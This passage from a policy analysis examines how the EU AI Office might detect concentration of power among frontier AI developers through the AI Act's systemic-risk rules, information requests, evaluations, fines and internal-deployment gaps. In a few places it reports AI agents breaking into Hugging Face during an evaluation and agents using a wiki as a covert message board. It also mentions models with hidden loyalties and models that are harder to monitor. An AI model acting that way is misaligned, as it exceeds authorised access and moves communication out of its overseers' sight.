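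They propose four features for recognising a systemic risk: the scale of the harm, collective harm that exceeds the sum of individual harms, possible irreversibility, and complex connections that let failures cascade. They also describe four levels at which such a risk can arise. At the first, many organisations rely on a single model, so one fault affects all of them at once. At the second, several models fail together because they share training data or design. The other two levels concern models built into large online platforms and into institutions such as courts, banks and police forces.

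The first level is close to what the Code's drafters removed in March 2025, and it would be hard to fit into the Act's definition. If hundreds of applications run on one model, a fault can spread along the value chain, but if that model is old and cheap, the risk would not be specific to high-impact capabilities. A research lead meets the specificity requirement more easily than the requirement that the risk can spread.

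Hacker and colleagues prefer the approach of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, whether or not their technology is advanced. The law lists the kinds of harm they must assess and does not require that the harm affect the market. Under the AI Act, a model's risks can stop counting as systemic because a competitor releases a better model, even if as many people use the old one as before. The compute presumption may keep the old model in the systemic-risk tier, but its provider could argue that the remaining risks are no longer specific to the frontier. Excluding those risks would be the wrong result for someone monitoring dependence, because a hospital that relies on a model does not become less dependent on it when a better one is released.

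They recommend dropping the link to the most advanced models and the condition about the EU market from the definition. Dropping both would remove the main obstacles to treating dependence on a few models as a systemic risk. Legislators could then decide separately which models are subject to extra duties, for instance to spare small developers.

Hacker and colleagues test their framework on discrimination, hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and environmental damage, but not on concentration of power. Some of their reasoning would still apply to it. They accept environmental damage as a systemic risk under the present Act because the most advanced models use disproportionate amounts of energy and water, although lesser models use them too. One could similarly argue that concentration of power qualifies because the most advanced models cost so much to develop that few companies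 can afford to build them. But such arguments could turn almost any large social problem linked to AI into a duty for model providers. The Code's chairs wanted to avoid this, and their insistence on the most advanced models follows the Act's present wording more closely than Hacker and colleagues' argument does. That argument is strongest as a proposal for changing the wording.

They also doubt that the open-ended route in Measure 2.1 will work. They argue that the Code clearly focuses on the four specified risks, so it is uncertain whether providers will consider any others in practice.

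### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's public summary of its Framework, released in May 2026, supports that doubt. The company describes a broad process for identifying risks, drawing on its own research, outside experts, industry bodies and governments, but the systemic risks it identifies are exactly the four that the Code specifies.

OpenAI's definition of systemic risk also suits sudden disasters better than gradual shifts in power. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A lead that grew month by month might never produce such an incident. The loss-of-control category includes self-improving AI, but it concerns the danger that people can no longer direct or shut down the model. It would not cover OpenAI keeping full control of a self-improving model and using it to outpace every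 competitor.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary document on catastrophic risks, comes closer to the subject. The company uses separate documents for legal duties that differ from the policy or go beyond it. One of the policy's thresholds covers AI that can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where rapid progress could disrupt "the global balance of power", such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research. It will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause.

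This threshold weakens the argument that tiers are unsuitable for concentration of power. Anthropic has defined a measurable level of capability at which it expects the balance of power to be at risk, and a signatory could forecast when it would reach such a level.

The safeguards for the threshold mostly address theft and misuse. Anthropic recommends that all frontier developers adopt controls strong enough to stop even a chief executive from bypassing the company's rules on using its models, though it does not promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It plans to keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, can now request outside reviews of its risk reports and must approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026).

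These measures would make it harder for one executive or a small group of employees to seize control of a powerful model, one of the dangers that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. But they would not limit the company's own lead, and better protection against theft would help preserve it.

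## What can the AI Office find out by asking, testing and fining?

No standard document shows the AI Office who owns a provider or how many chips it has, but the Office can also question providers and test their models. Articles 88 to 94 of the AI Act contain these powers, and Article 101 adds fines. Article 88 gives the Commission its exclusive role. Article 89 lets the Office monitor whether providers comply with the Act and whether signatories keep to the Code of Practice. It doesn't mention monitoring the market as a whole, so officials have to learn about concentration while checking a company's compliance or investigating a risk.

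### From a conversation to a recall

The AI Office can choose to start a case with a structured dialogue, in which officials talk with the provider before making a formal demand. It can hold another dialogue at each later stage. For instance, before requesting access to a model, it can ask how the provider has tested the model internally and what safeguards the provider uses.

If talking is not enough, the Commission can send a request for information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the request can cover the documentation that providers already have to keep and any other information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". It must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

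The Office can then evaluate the model, either itself or through independent experts. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it may do this for any general-purpose model if the provider's answers are insufficient to judge compliance, or for a systemic-risk model to investigate systemic risks at EU level. It must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before either kind of evaluation. The Commission can demand access through an API or by other technical means, and it can ask for source code.

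According to its *Article 93* page, the European Commission can then require a provider to comply with its general duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can require risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The provider can also offer commitments during the dialogue. If the Commission accepts them, it makes them binding and closes the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where a company can settle a case without a finding that it broke the rules. The remedies differ, because Article 93 does not mention breaking up a company or making it share its technology with competitors.

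Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights that companies have under EU product law, such as the right to know the reasons for a decision and to respond to it.

### How large can a fine be?

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of its turnover.

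The same maximum applies whether a provider breaks the rules, ignores a request for information, gives a misleading answer, refuses access to a model or fails to carry out a measure. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for withholding information or access, but Article 101 does not include one. To fine a provider, the Commission must find that it acted intentionally or negligently, and must hear its response to the preliminary findings. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

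This gives companies a strong reason to answer truthfully, but a company with a large secret lead might still prefer to pay the fine. Article 101 lists factors for setting the amount of periodic penalty payments, which accumulate until a company complies, but it doesn't give the Commission the power to impose them on model providers. The Commission could presumably send a new request and fine a second refusal, but that takes time, and a lead in AI may last only months.

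Calculating a fine may require information about ownership. Article 101 refers to the turnover of the provider, which may be one company in a much larger group. Suppose a subsidiary like OpenAI's Irish company had a turnover of €400 million and its group had €20 billion. The maximum fine would be €15 million based on the subsidiary's turnover and €600 million based on the group's. Competition law normally counts the whole group's turnover on the basis of the term "undertaking", which Article 101 does not use. To use the group's turnover, the Commission would have to establish which companies belong to the group, but it would do so only at the end of a case and only for the company it was fining.

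### Could the Office ask about owners and total compute?

A request for information must be necessary to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. None of the duties on model providers depends on who their shareholders are, so a request for a list of shareholders would probably fail that test. It would be more likely to pass if officials linked it to a particular duty.

The security obligation is the most promising link between the AI Office's powers and concentration. Providers of systemic-risk models must protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. To check this, officials need to know which data centres hold the model's parameters, who runs them, and what the cloud contract says about access. The answers would identify the cloud supplier and might show what it could do in a dispute with the provider, which is part of what a monitor wants to know about control.

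The Code's independence rule for outside evaluators also gives officials a reason to ask about a signatory's corporate ties, because they can't verify independence without knowing which companies are the signatory's subsidiaries and associates. The answers wouldn't necessarily identify the people and funds that control the signatory.

A question about total compute is easier to justify. The Code lists access to computing power among the possible sources of systemic risk, and a model that can automate AI research is more of a concern in a company with a million chips than in one with ten thousand. Officials could also reasonably argue that they need to know a signatory's total compute to judge whether it gives its risk staff enough, as Commitment 8 requires. The company might reply that the figure for its risk staff is sufficient, and a court could agree. Meta has not signed the Code, so the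 Office would have to base a question to Meta on the Act's more general duty to assess and reduce systemic risks.

The AI Office would find it much harder to defend sending every provider an annual questionnaire about who owns it and how many chips it has than asking one company a question tied to that company's duties.

The Commission must also address its request to the provider or the provider's representative. It cannot use Article 91 to question an investment fund that holds a stake in an AI developer, or a company that only rents out chips. Some of the largest investors and cloud suppliers, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon, are also model providers, so the Commission can send them requests, but only for information it needs to assess their own compliance. It could ask Google how Gemini is secured, but a question about Google's rights as an investor in Anthropic would have little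 to do with Google's duties for Gemini. Competition investigators have wider powers to question third parties.

The Office can partly get round this by asking the developer instead. Anthropic, for example, could hand over its contracts with Google where they bear on the security of its models. Officials would then see the terms, but they would not learn about agreements the developer had no part in, such as a deal between two of its investors on how to vote.

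### What can one evaluation show about rival models?

An evaluation measures one model. If that model completes 70% of a difficult set of hacking tasks, officials know that it is dangerous. They don't know whether its developer leads the field, because the best competing model might complete 68% of the tasks or only 15%.

To find the gap, the Office has to give several models the same tasks under the same conditions. For models on general sale, it can buy access like any other customer. Article 92 also lets it demand what customers can't buy, such as a version without safeguards or a way to run the model for much longer on each task. The Office would need to justify its demand to each provider separately. That shouldn't be difficult for cyberattack or loss of control, because every signatory has to treat these risks as systemic. It would be difficult for a general comparison of research ability,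 unless the Office treated concentration of power as a systemic risk under Article 92. The Commission did not include concentration of power among the large-scale harms it listed when enforcement began.

Testing models on identical tasks does not make their scores comparable if testers count the results differently. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This is a cautious choice, and OpenAI disclosed it. But suppose two models each complete 60 tasks out of 100, refuse 30 and fail 10. If one company counts refusals as successes and the other counts them as failures, they would report 90% and 60%. An official comparing the two reports would see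 a large lead, even though the models performed equally well.

Martino Lena complains more broadly that the Office enforces the rules using definitions the providers wrote. She proposes that the Office keep a public list of the points in a model's life where such judgements are unavoidable, and that each provider state what it decided at each point and why. Officials could then see which companies differ from the rest. Her purpose is accountability for safety, but the list would also help officials correct scores before comparing them. The Office would need the list less for tests it runs itself, since it could apply one scoring rule to every model.

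Source code could help explain a capability gap. If officials found a much more efficient method in the leader's training code, they would have reason to think that its lead came from know-how and might last until others discovered the method. They would also have to inspect competitors' code to be sure that those companies lacked it. Such an inquiry would be very intrusive, and there is no sign so far that the Commission has attempted one.

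### Alerts, complaints and tips

Under Article 90, the scientific panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk tier. An alert can prompt an evaluation, but the Commission decides whether to act on it.

The panel's experts can follow the whole field without waiting for a company to report something. They can also ask the Commission to request information they need for their own tasks, if the request is necessary and proportionate. This may be the best legal route for questions about relative capability, because the panel's tasks go beyond checking compliance and include helping to develop methods for evaluating models and advising on which models belong in the tier. A request for comparable test results from the ten leading developers would fit these tasks well, but a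 request for their shareholder agreements would not. Even by this route, requests can go only to providers.

Companies that build AI products on someone else's model can complain if they think the model's provider has broken its duties. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lists possible subjects, such as missing technical documentation, poor cybersecurity, or a failure to give downstream companies the information they are entitled to. These companies also see the effects of depending on a supplier, such as price rises, models withdrawn at short notice, or earlier access for a competitor. But they can't complain about these through this channel, because none of them is in itself a breach of the model rules.

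Complainants must also identify themselves and explain how they qualify, although the Commission promises to treat complaints confidentially. Because a supplier might still guess who had complained, a company that relies completely on a single model has more reason to stay quiet than one that could easily switch. Complaints could therefore be least common where companies are most dependent on one model.

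The whistleblower tool accepts anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to a provider or to an organisation that uses AI, and these should concern possible violations that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust. An employee could reveal things that officials would not have known to ask about, such as an executive who bypasses the company's access controls, or a model with a hidden loyalty of the kind Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. However, a company does not break the Act by being far ahead, so an employee who knows of a large lead may not think there is anything to report. The Office also can't plan its monitoring around tips that may never come.

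### AI products and Article 75

The Office has a separate set of powers over some AI products. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 75* page puts it in charge of products built on a model from the same company or group, and of AI that forms part of the largest online platforms and search engines.

The investigative powers for these products are in some ways stronger than those for models. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) explains that new Articles 75a to 75d provide for inspections, binding commitments, fines, periodic penalty payments and rights of defence. Articles 88 to 94 give the Office no power to inspect a model provider. The Office could therefore inspect a company about the assistant in its search engine, but not about the model behind the assistant, unless the model mattered to the product case.

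In October 2026, the Commission published draft rules of procedure for these cases. According to Rijo, the Commission would have five years to impose a fine, and each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a total of ten years. Companies could see the case file only through outside advisers. That protection would matter in a case comparing several companies, where the file could easily contain a competitor's secrets.

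Article 75 could help detect concentration mainly by letting officials gradually build a record of which corporate groups own both a leading model and the products that bring it to millions of people. The record would not include minority investors or exclusive supply deals between separate companies.

The exceptions to the Office's exclusive competence over a company's own products cover many of those for which dependence would matter most. They include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, AI used in critical infrastructure or the courts, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. The Office also lacks exclusive competence when a company builds a product on an unrelated developer's model, which is the most common form of dependence. National authorities supervise most of these products, so evidence that many hospitals or banks rely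 on one model would be spread across 27 countries.

Some of it can reach the AI Office. If a national authority can't finish investigating a high-risk product because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the Office to enforce access. The Office must then supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. A national authority can also ask the Office to look into a suspected breach by a company under the Office's supervision, and the Office must answer within four months. If requests from a dozen countries all concerned products built on the same model, officials would have a hint that dependence on it was widespread. But they would hear only about products under investigation, and a model that caused no trouble could be far more widely used.

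### Enforcement from August to December 2026

In May 2026, the AI Office could not yet compel access to models. A Commission spokesman said that month that OpenAI had offered access but that talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage, KFGO reported.

The first formal requests went out on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information". *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. The Commission did not name the companies. Its vice-president Henna Virkkunen described the contents in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Developers of some of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators,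 what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, including those that had not published a summary of their training data.

According to Euractiv, if a company doesn't answer a request, the Commission can issue a new one, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that too.

Which companies received formal requests affects how well the Office can measure concentration. Virkkunen said the Commission did not write to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some of them, and Cornelißen reports that the requests went mainly to companies outside those informal talks. The Commission said it was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, but has not said whether either received a formal request in August. Article 101 penalises misleading answers to formal requests but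 does not mention statements made in informal talks. If the two leading language-model developers gave their information mostly informally, the Office has weaker guarantees that their answers are accurate than it has for companies further behind, which makes the gap between them harder to measure. The talks may still produce fuller answers than formal requests would, since companies tend to volunteer more when they are less worried about legal consequences.

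After OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, a member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog, according to Euronext. But Euronext also reported that Commission officials told reporters OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of their incidents before these became public.

In September, the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about a different case, in which the company's agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. By 10 September, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. This is the most useful step so far for comparing competitors, because one public body can give both models the same tasks, but it covers only two companies and presumably only cybersecurity. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman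 raised the possibility of a recall. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously done so publicly in connection with specific incidents.

The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in November. According to a report summarised by Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where in the EU they had effects, and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor. Uuk's newsletter describes a meeting on 16 November at which the AI Office gave its advisory forum a review of technological developments, including capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research and development. The Office is therefore already following the trend behind Korinek and Vipra's intelligence feedback loop. If it broke that review down by developer, it could begin to monitor concentration.

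By early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced a formal evaluation, a measure under Article 93 or a fine for a model provider. Its known questions concern security, testing, copyright and incidents. Some of the answers, especially on physical security, may identify data centres and cloud suppliers, but none of the questions is known to cover ownership, total compute or who leads. The organisations behind the open letter to EU leaders want the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Four months is a short time for a new enforcer, and the first cases were likely to follow the summer's incidents.

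### Does the Office have enough staff?

The AI Office had 145 staff in six teams in July 2026, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure of 36 for the unit that handles evaluations.

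Recommended staffing levels are much higher. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, one of the organisations behind the open letter, which called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the compliance and safety units alone, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Those two units have 72 people, less than half of either figure. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to these two units, the total would be 110. Some will probably have to work on AI products instead, since the Office has just taken on responsibility for more of them.

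If the safety team were divided evenly among the twelve developers that Epoch AI lists above the compute threshold, each developer would get about three people. Those three would have to read the company's documents, follow up its incidents, and test models that may change every few months. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research and advocacy organisation, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement and that they should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. That is sensible for managing risk, but it would leave little time for the companies just behind them, which a monitor of concentration also has to follow.

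Christoph notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, and the Office must find experts who don't depend on the companies they test. Mätzler reports that the Office has at least appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and evaluation.

### Hungary's proposal for teams inside laboratories

In October 2026, Hungary published an informal discussion paper proposing EU supervision inside AI companies. According to Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*, a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts would take part while companies develop and test their most advanced systems. The team would assess risks and could slow or stop the development of models it judged dangerous. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, promoted the idea at a meeting of EU ministers on 1 December. He argued that companies' voluntary promises are not enough and that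 EU members would be more effective acting together than separately.

Recent events support his point about voluntary access. Martino Lena writes that Anthropic did not let the UK's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, and a few days later committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Both decisions were up to the company, and it could reverse the second.

A permanent team in a laboratory would learn more about concentration than the Office could from any exchange of letters. Its members would see how many chips the researchers had, how much of the research the company's own AI was doing, and whether the next model was weeks or years ahead of the current one. If the same experts worked in several laboratories, they could compare companies directly, without relying on each company's definitions. They could also carry trade secrets between companies, since an expert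 who has seen a better training method in one laboratory can't forget it when working in the next. The EU could keep separate teams and let a small group in Brussels compare their findings, but this would require more staff than the Office now has.

The proposal would almost certainly need new legislation. Article 92 allows evaluations for stated reasons, not a permanent presence. Article 93 lets the Commission take a model off the EU market but gives it no express power to stop a company from developing one. Most of the leading laboratories are also outside the EU, and a government that regards its AI companies as a strategic asset might not let foreign officials work inside them, even if EU law required it.

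## Would the rules notice capability that a company keeps to itself?

The AI Office receives most of its information about a model only if the developer offers that model in the EU. But a developer may gain most from a model it reserves for its own researchers, because selling access would let competitors use the model in their own research and perhaps distil it. If the model doubles the pace of the company's research, as in Anthropic's calculation, each month of exclusive use adds a month to the company's lead.

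Researchers use the term "internal deployment" for a developer's use of its own model inside the company, whether or not it also offers the model to others. Internal deployment has the same effect on concentration whatever the motive, but companies have good reasons for it. Staff can find faults before customers do, and a company that thinks its model is dangerous may be right to hold it back.

### Models that outsiders could not use

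*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary, gives examples from developers' own publications of companies keeping AI capability to themselves. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Anthropic's staff used versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 before customers could, and OpenAI's staff did the same with GPT-5.5. Google built a coding agent called AlphaEvolve on its Gemini models and used it to improve its data centres, its chip designs and the training of Gemini. This use of AlphaEvolve is a modest version of the intelligence feedback loop that Korinek and Vipra describe.

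Pistillo also cites a METR report on February and March 2026, which estimated that developers' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. That short lead is somewhat reassuring, but the average would also be two months if one company had an eight-month lead and three others had none.

According to a note by Vassilevska Williams, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof behind *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, her October 2026 paper with Alman. The two researchers then simplified and strengthened the proof. The paper refutes standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve two problems: finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The speedups are tiny. The running time for the first problem now grows with the size of the list to the power 1.9992, where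 computer scientists had assumed that 2 was essentially the limit.

Outsiders learned from a paper about algorithms that Anthropic had a very capable model that customers could not use. The result doesn't show how much better that model was than the ones Anthropic was selling, which might have found the proof too.

Some developers also choose an intermediate course and release a model only to selected partners, as Anthropic did with its Mythos models.

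### What the Act covers and what it leaves out

Under Article 2(1), the AI Act applies to providers that place a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. For AI products, which the Act calls AI systems, it also applies to providers that put the system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". The article does not mention putting a model into service.

Three provisions exclude research. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" from the Act until the system or model is on the market or in service. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".

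Together, these provisions seem to put an unreleased model well outside the Act, but Recital 97 complicates this reading. Under the recital, a model counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The exception is a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The next sentence of the recital is that systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations" (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*).

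In its questions and answers from before the Code of Practice was finished, the European Commission interpreted this as a third condition: a developer can use the exception for internal processes only if the model does not pose systemic risk. That would bring the most capable internal models under the Act. The Commission's later General FAQ is less clear because it doesn't mention this condition. It counts internal use as placing the model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU.

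Other parts of the Act clearly apply before a model is released. A provider must notify the European Commission once it knows that a model will meet the compute threshold, which can be before training begins. Article 55 extends risk assessment to a model's development, and under the Commission's guidelines, that assessment should run continuously from the start of the large pre-training run.

### One model from planning to release

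Suppose an American company that has signed the Code plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP and intends to sell the model in the EU. On the Commission's interpretation, the AI Office would automatically receive the following:

| Month | Event | What the company owes the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| January | The company plans the training run | A notification within two weeks, and a Framework that it must approve within four weeks of notifying |
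| March | Training starts | Nothing new |
| July | Staff begin using the finished model | Reports of serious incidents, if there are any |
| September | Ten partners outside the EU get access | Reports of serious incidents, if there are any |
| December | The company offers the model in the EU | A Model Report, by the day it does so |

Crossing the threshold makes no difference in this example because the company has already notified the Commission. If training takes four months at a steady pace, the model passes 10^25 FLOP after about six days. A company that had expected to stay below the threshold would have to notify the Commission when it learned that the model would cross it.

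The AI Office would therefore know of the model for 11 months before receiving a report on what it can do. The company's own researchers would be using the model for the last five of those months. If it doubled their pace, the company would gain five months on its competitors before the Model Report was due.

The company has duties in between. Under the European Commission's safety chapter, signatories run simpler tests at points they choose in advance, such as when training reaches a certain amount of compute or when who has access changes. They also promise to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. So in July the company should already have test results and a decision about internal use. It doesn't have to send them to the Office, but officials could ask for them.

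The Framework is the document most likely to give the Office early warning. It must take into account the models that the signatory is developing, selling "and/or using", and it includes forecasts of when the company will have a model in a higher risk tier. On that wording, a model that only staff can use counts as much as one on sale. If the company expected its July model to reach the top tier for cyberattack, the forecast should give a date around July, whatever the release date. Officials therefore have good reason to ask each company whether its forecasts include internal models, since a company that counted only releases would give a date in December.

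The September release to partners could also bring the Model Report forward. The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market, as listed by the law firm Freshfields, include offering it through an API or a cloud service and copying it onto a customer's computers. The Act sets no minimum number of customers, and the supply can be free. Giving one bank in Frankfurt access would therefore probably be enough to make the report due in September. But the company could avoid this by choosing only partners outside the EU, or by asking its international partners to keep the model away from their European staff.

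### Do the duties really start before release?

The timeline depends on the Commission's view that some duties apply during development. A company could object that Article 2(8) excludes development activity and that guidelines can't override an article. It could add that the Act defines a provider as a company that places a model on the market, so the company has no duties as the model's provider before then.

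The objection is weak for the notification duty, which applies when a company learns that its model "will" meet the threshold. According to one of the recitals, developers can know this before training ends, so the duty would make little sense if it bound nobody until release. The objection is stronger for risk assessment, because a company could argue that it complies with Article 55 if, by the time of release, it has assessed the risks that arose during development. The Commission would reply that an assessment made at release can't reduce risks the company already ran during development.

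The Commission said it would clarify this question, but its guidelines offered no significant explanation when they came out, according to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The European Commission's General FAQ has wording that supports either answer. According to one sentence, providers must notify the Commission "when developing a model with systemic risk", while according to another, they must notify the AI Office about systemic-risk models "to be placed on the EU market".

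Even the Commission's questions and answers apply the early duties to models "intended for" the market. Only the company knows what it intends, and it may not have decided. A company could train a model with no plan to sell it, use it internally for eight months and then decide to offer it in Europe. If the duty to notify depends on intention, the AI Office would learn of the model only then. A company that had planned to sell an identical model from the start would have notified the Office before training began. A company that wanted secrecy could therefore excuse a late notification by saying that it had not planned to sell the model.

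The first enforcement cases could settle part of this question. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) concerns incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic. If any of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation ran on a model that was not yet on the EU market, OpenAI could argue that Article 2(8) excludes that testing. The Commission would then have to argue that the Act covers risks from development.

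### A model never offered in the EU

Now suppose the American company never sells its model. Its researchers use it to design the next model, write training code and run experiments.

On a narrow reading of the Act, the company has no obligations to the AI Office for this model. It has not placed the model on the market, Article 2(1) doesn't cover putting a model into service, and Article 3(63) excludes a model used for research before release. The final guidelines also support this reading. Orrick notes that they tied every example of market placement to the EU or European market.

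Pistillo sets out a broader reading. To be useful for research, a model needs an interface, access to the company's code and permission to use its computers, and adding these makes it part of an AI system. When staff start working with the system, the company has put it into service for its own use, and under recital 97 the model then counts as placed on the market.

Pistillo also considers a shorter argument, that any use of a model in the company's own business counts as placing it on the market. EU deforestation rules define commercial activity in a similar way. But Pistillo finds the argument based on recital 97 more persuasive, because the shorter one stretches the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market" and would leave almost no difference between that and putting into service.

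One argument for the broader reading is that if the Act covered internal AI systems but not internal general-purpose models, it would cover systems built on narrow models while leaving out the most capable models. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that the Act exempts a model because it stays in-house.

The broader reading has two weaknesses. First, it relies on a recital, which can help courts interpret an article but can't contradict it. Second, the recital's sentence about systemic-risk models applies only to general-purpose models as the Act defines them, and Article 3(63) excludes research models from that definition. A company could therefore argue that its model, however capable, is not yet a general-purpose model.

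Supporters of the broader reading can answer that the recital describes the excluded research as the model's "sole purpose", a condition many internal models would not meet. Anthropic, for instance, described giving successive versions of Opus 4.6 to its staff for provisional use and evaluation, with more and more people adopting them. At some point, that testing became ordinary work. But the exclusion in Article 3(63) does not contain the word "sole", so this answer again depends on the recital.

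Location is a bigger problem for monitoring concentration. A system counts as in service for a company's own use only if that use is in the EU. The broader reading could therefore apply if engineers in Dublin work with the model, but probably not if the company restricts it to its San Francisco offices. Article 2(1) also covers foreign AI systems whose output is used in the EU, so it might apply if the San Francisco office sent the model's research results to Dublin. But that provision concerns systems rather than models, and recital 97 doesn't treat a model as placed on the market just because its results reach Europe. Since most leading laboratories are outside the EU, many could keep a model out of the Act by denying their European staff access to it.

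A company that sells nothing in the EU is even harder to reach. Foreign providers don't have to appoint a representative in the EU until they are about to place a model on the market there, so the AI Office would have no representative to write to.

#### Is automated AI research "scientific research"?

Even on the broader reading, Article 2(6) could exempt a company that built a model only to do research. The Act does not define scientific research and development, though one of its recitals distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products.

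Pistillo looks for guidance in EU chemicals law, which draws a similar distinction between scientific research and product research, based on scale and purpose. Under that law, scientific research means experiments under controlled conditions that use less than a tonne of a substance a year. Product research includes work to improve a production process, even in a full-size factory. The AI equivalent of a laboratory experiment might be training a model to deceive in order to study deception. Finding ways to use chips more efficiently in training would be product research.

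A project's scale is an unreliable guide to whether it is scientific research, as Pistillo admits. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous and purely scientific. The project's purpose is a better guide, but a general discovery about how models learn may end up in a product two years later.

The exclusion fairly clearly does not cover the models that matter most to concentration. A company that uses a model to build its next commercial model is doing product research, so the exclusion shouldn't apply. It also shouldn't apply to a general model that both proves theorems and writes training code, because the company did not develop it for science alone. An institute that trained a model only to do mathematics and never sold anything could claim the exclusion more easily.

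#### Internal models behind products on sale

An internal model can also come under the Act through the products it helps to make. Under the General FAQ, internal use counts if it is essential for providing a product or service to others. Suppose the company's secret model writes most of the training data for a smaller model that the company sells in Europe. The recital's wording supports two readings of this case. The Commission could argue that the secret model is essential because the company could not have made the product without it. The company would reply that "essential" refers to running the service, and that the smaller model still works after the secret one is switched off.

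The AI Office could learn that the secret model exists without winning that argument. The documentation for the smaller model must identify any models that generated its training data, and its Model Report describes other AI models that the company plans to use in further development. Officials could ask what those models are and how they compare with the ones on sale, which would get them a description of the internal model without having to classify it. This works only if the company sells something in the EU, and it gives the Office much less information than testing the internal model would.

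Officials could also ask a provider to list every model it has trained, or plans to train, above the compute threshold. The notification duty is a good basis for that question, because officials can't check whether a provider has notified the Commission of every model it should without knowing which models it has. The provider might refuse to list models it doesn't intend to sell in Europe, but the Commission would at least know that it had refused.

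Legislators can cover internal use explicitly, as California did in SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. Pistillo contrasts this with the AI Act, which contains no such clear statement. A similar sentence in the Act would remove most of the uncertainty about a model's purpose, but EU legislators would still have to decide how far to regulate use that is entirely outside the EU.

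### Was Claude Mythos Preview available in Europe?

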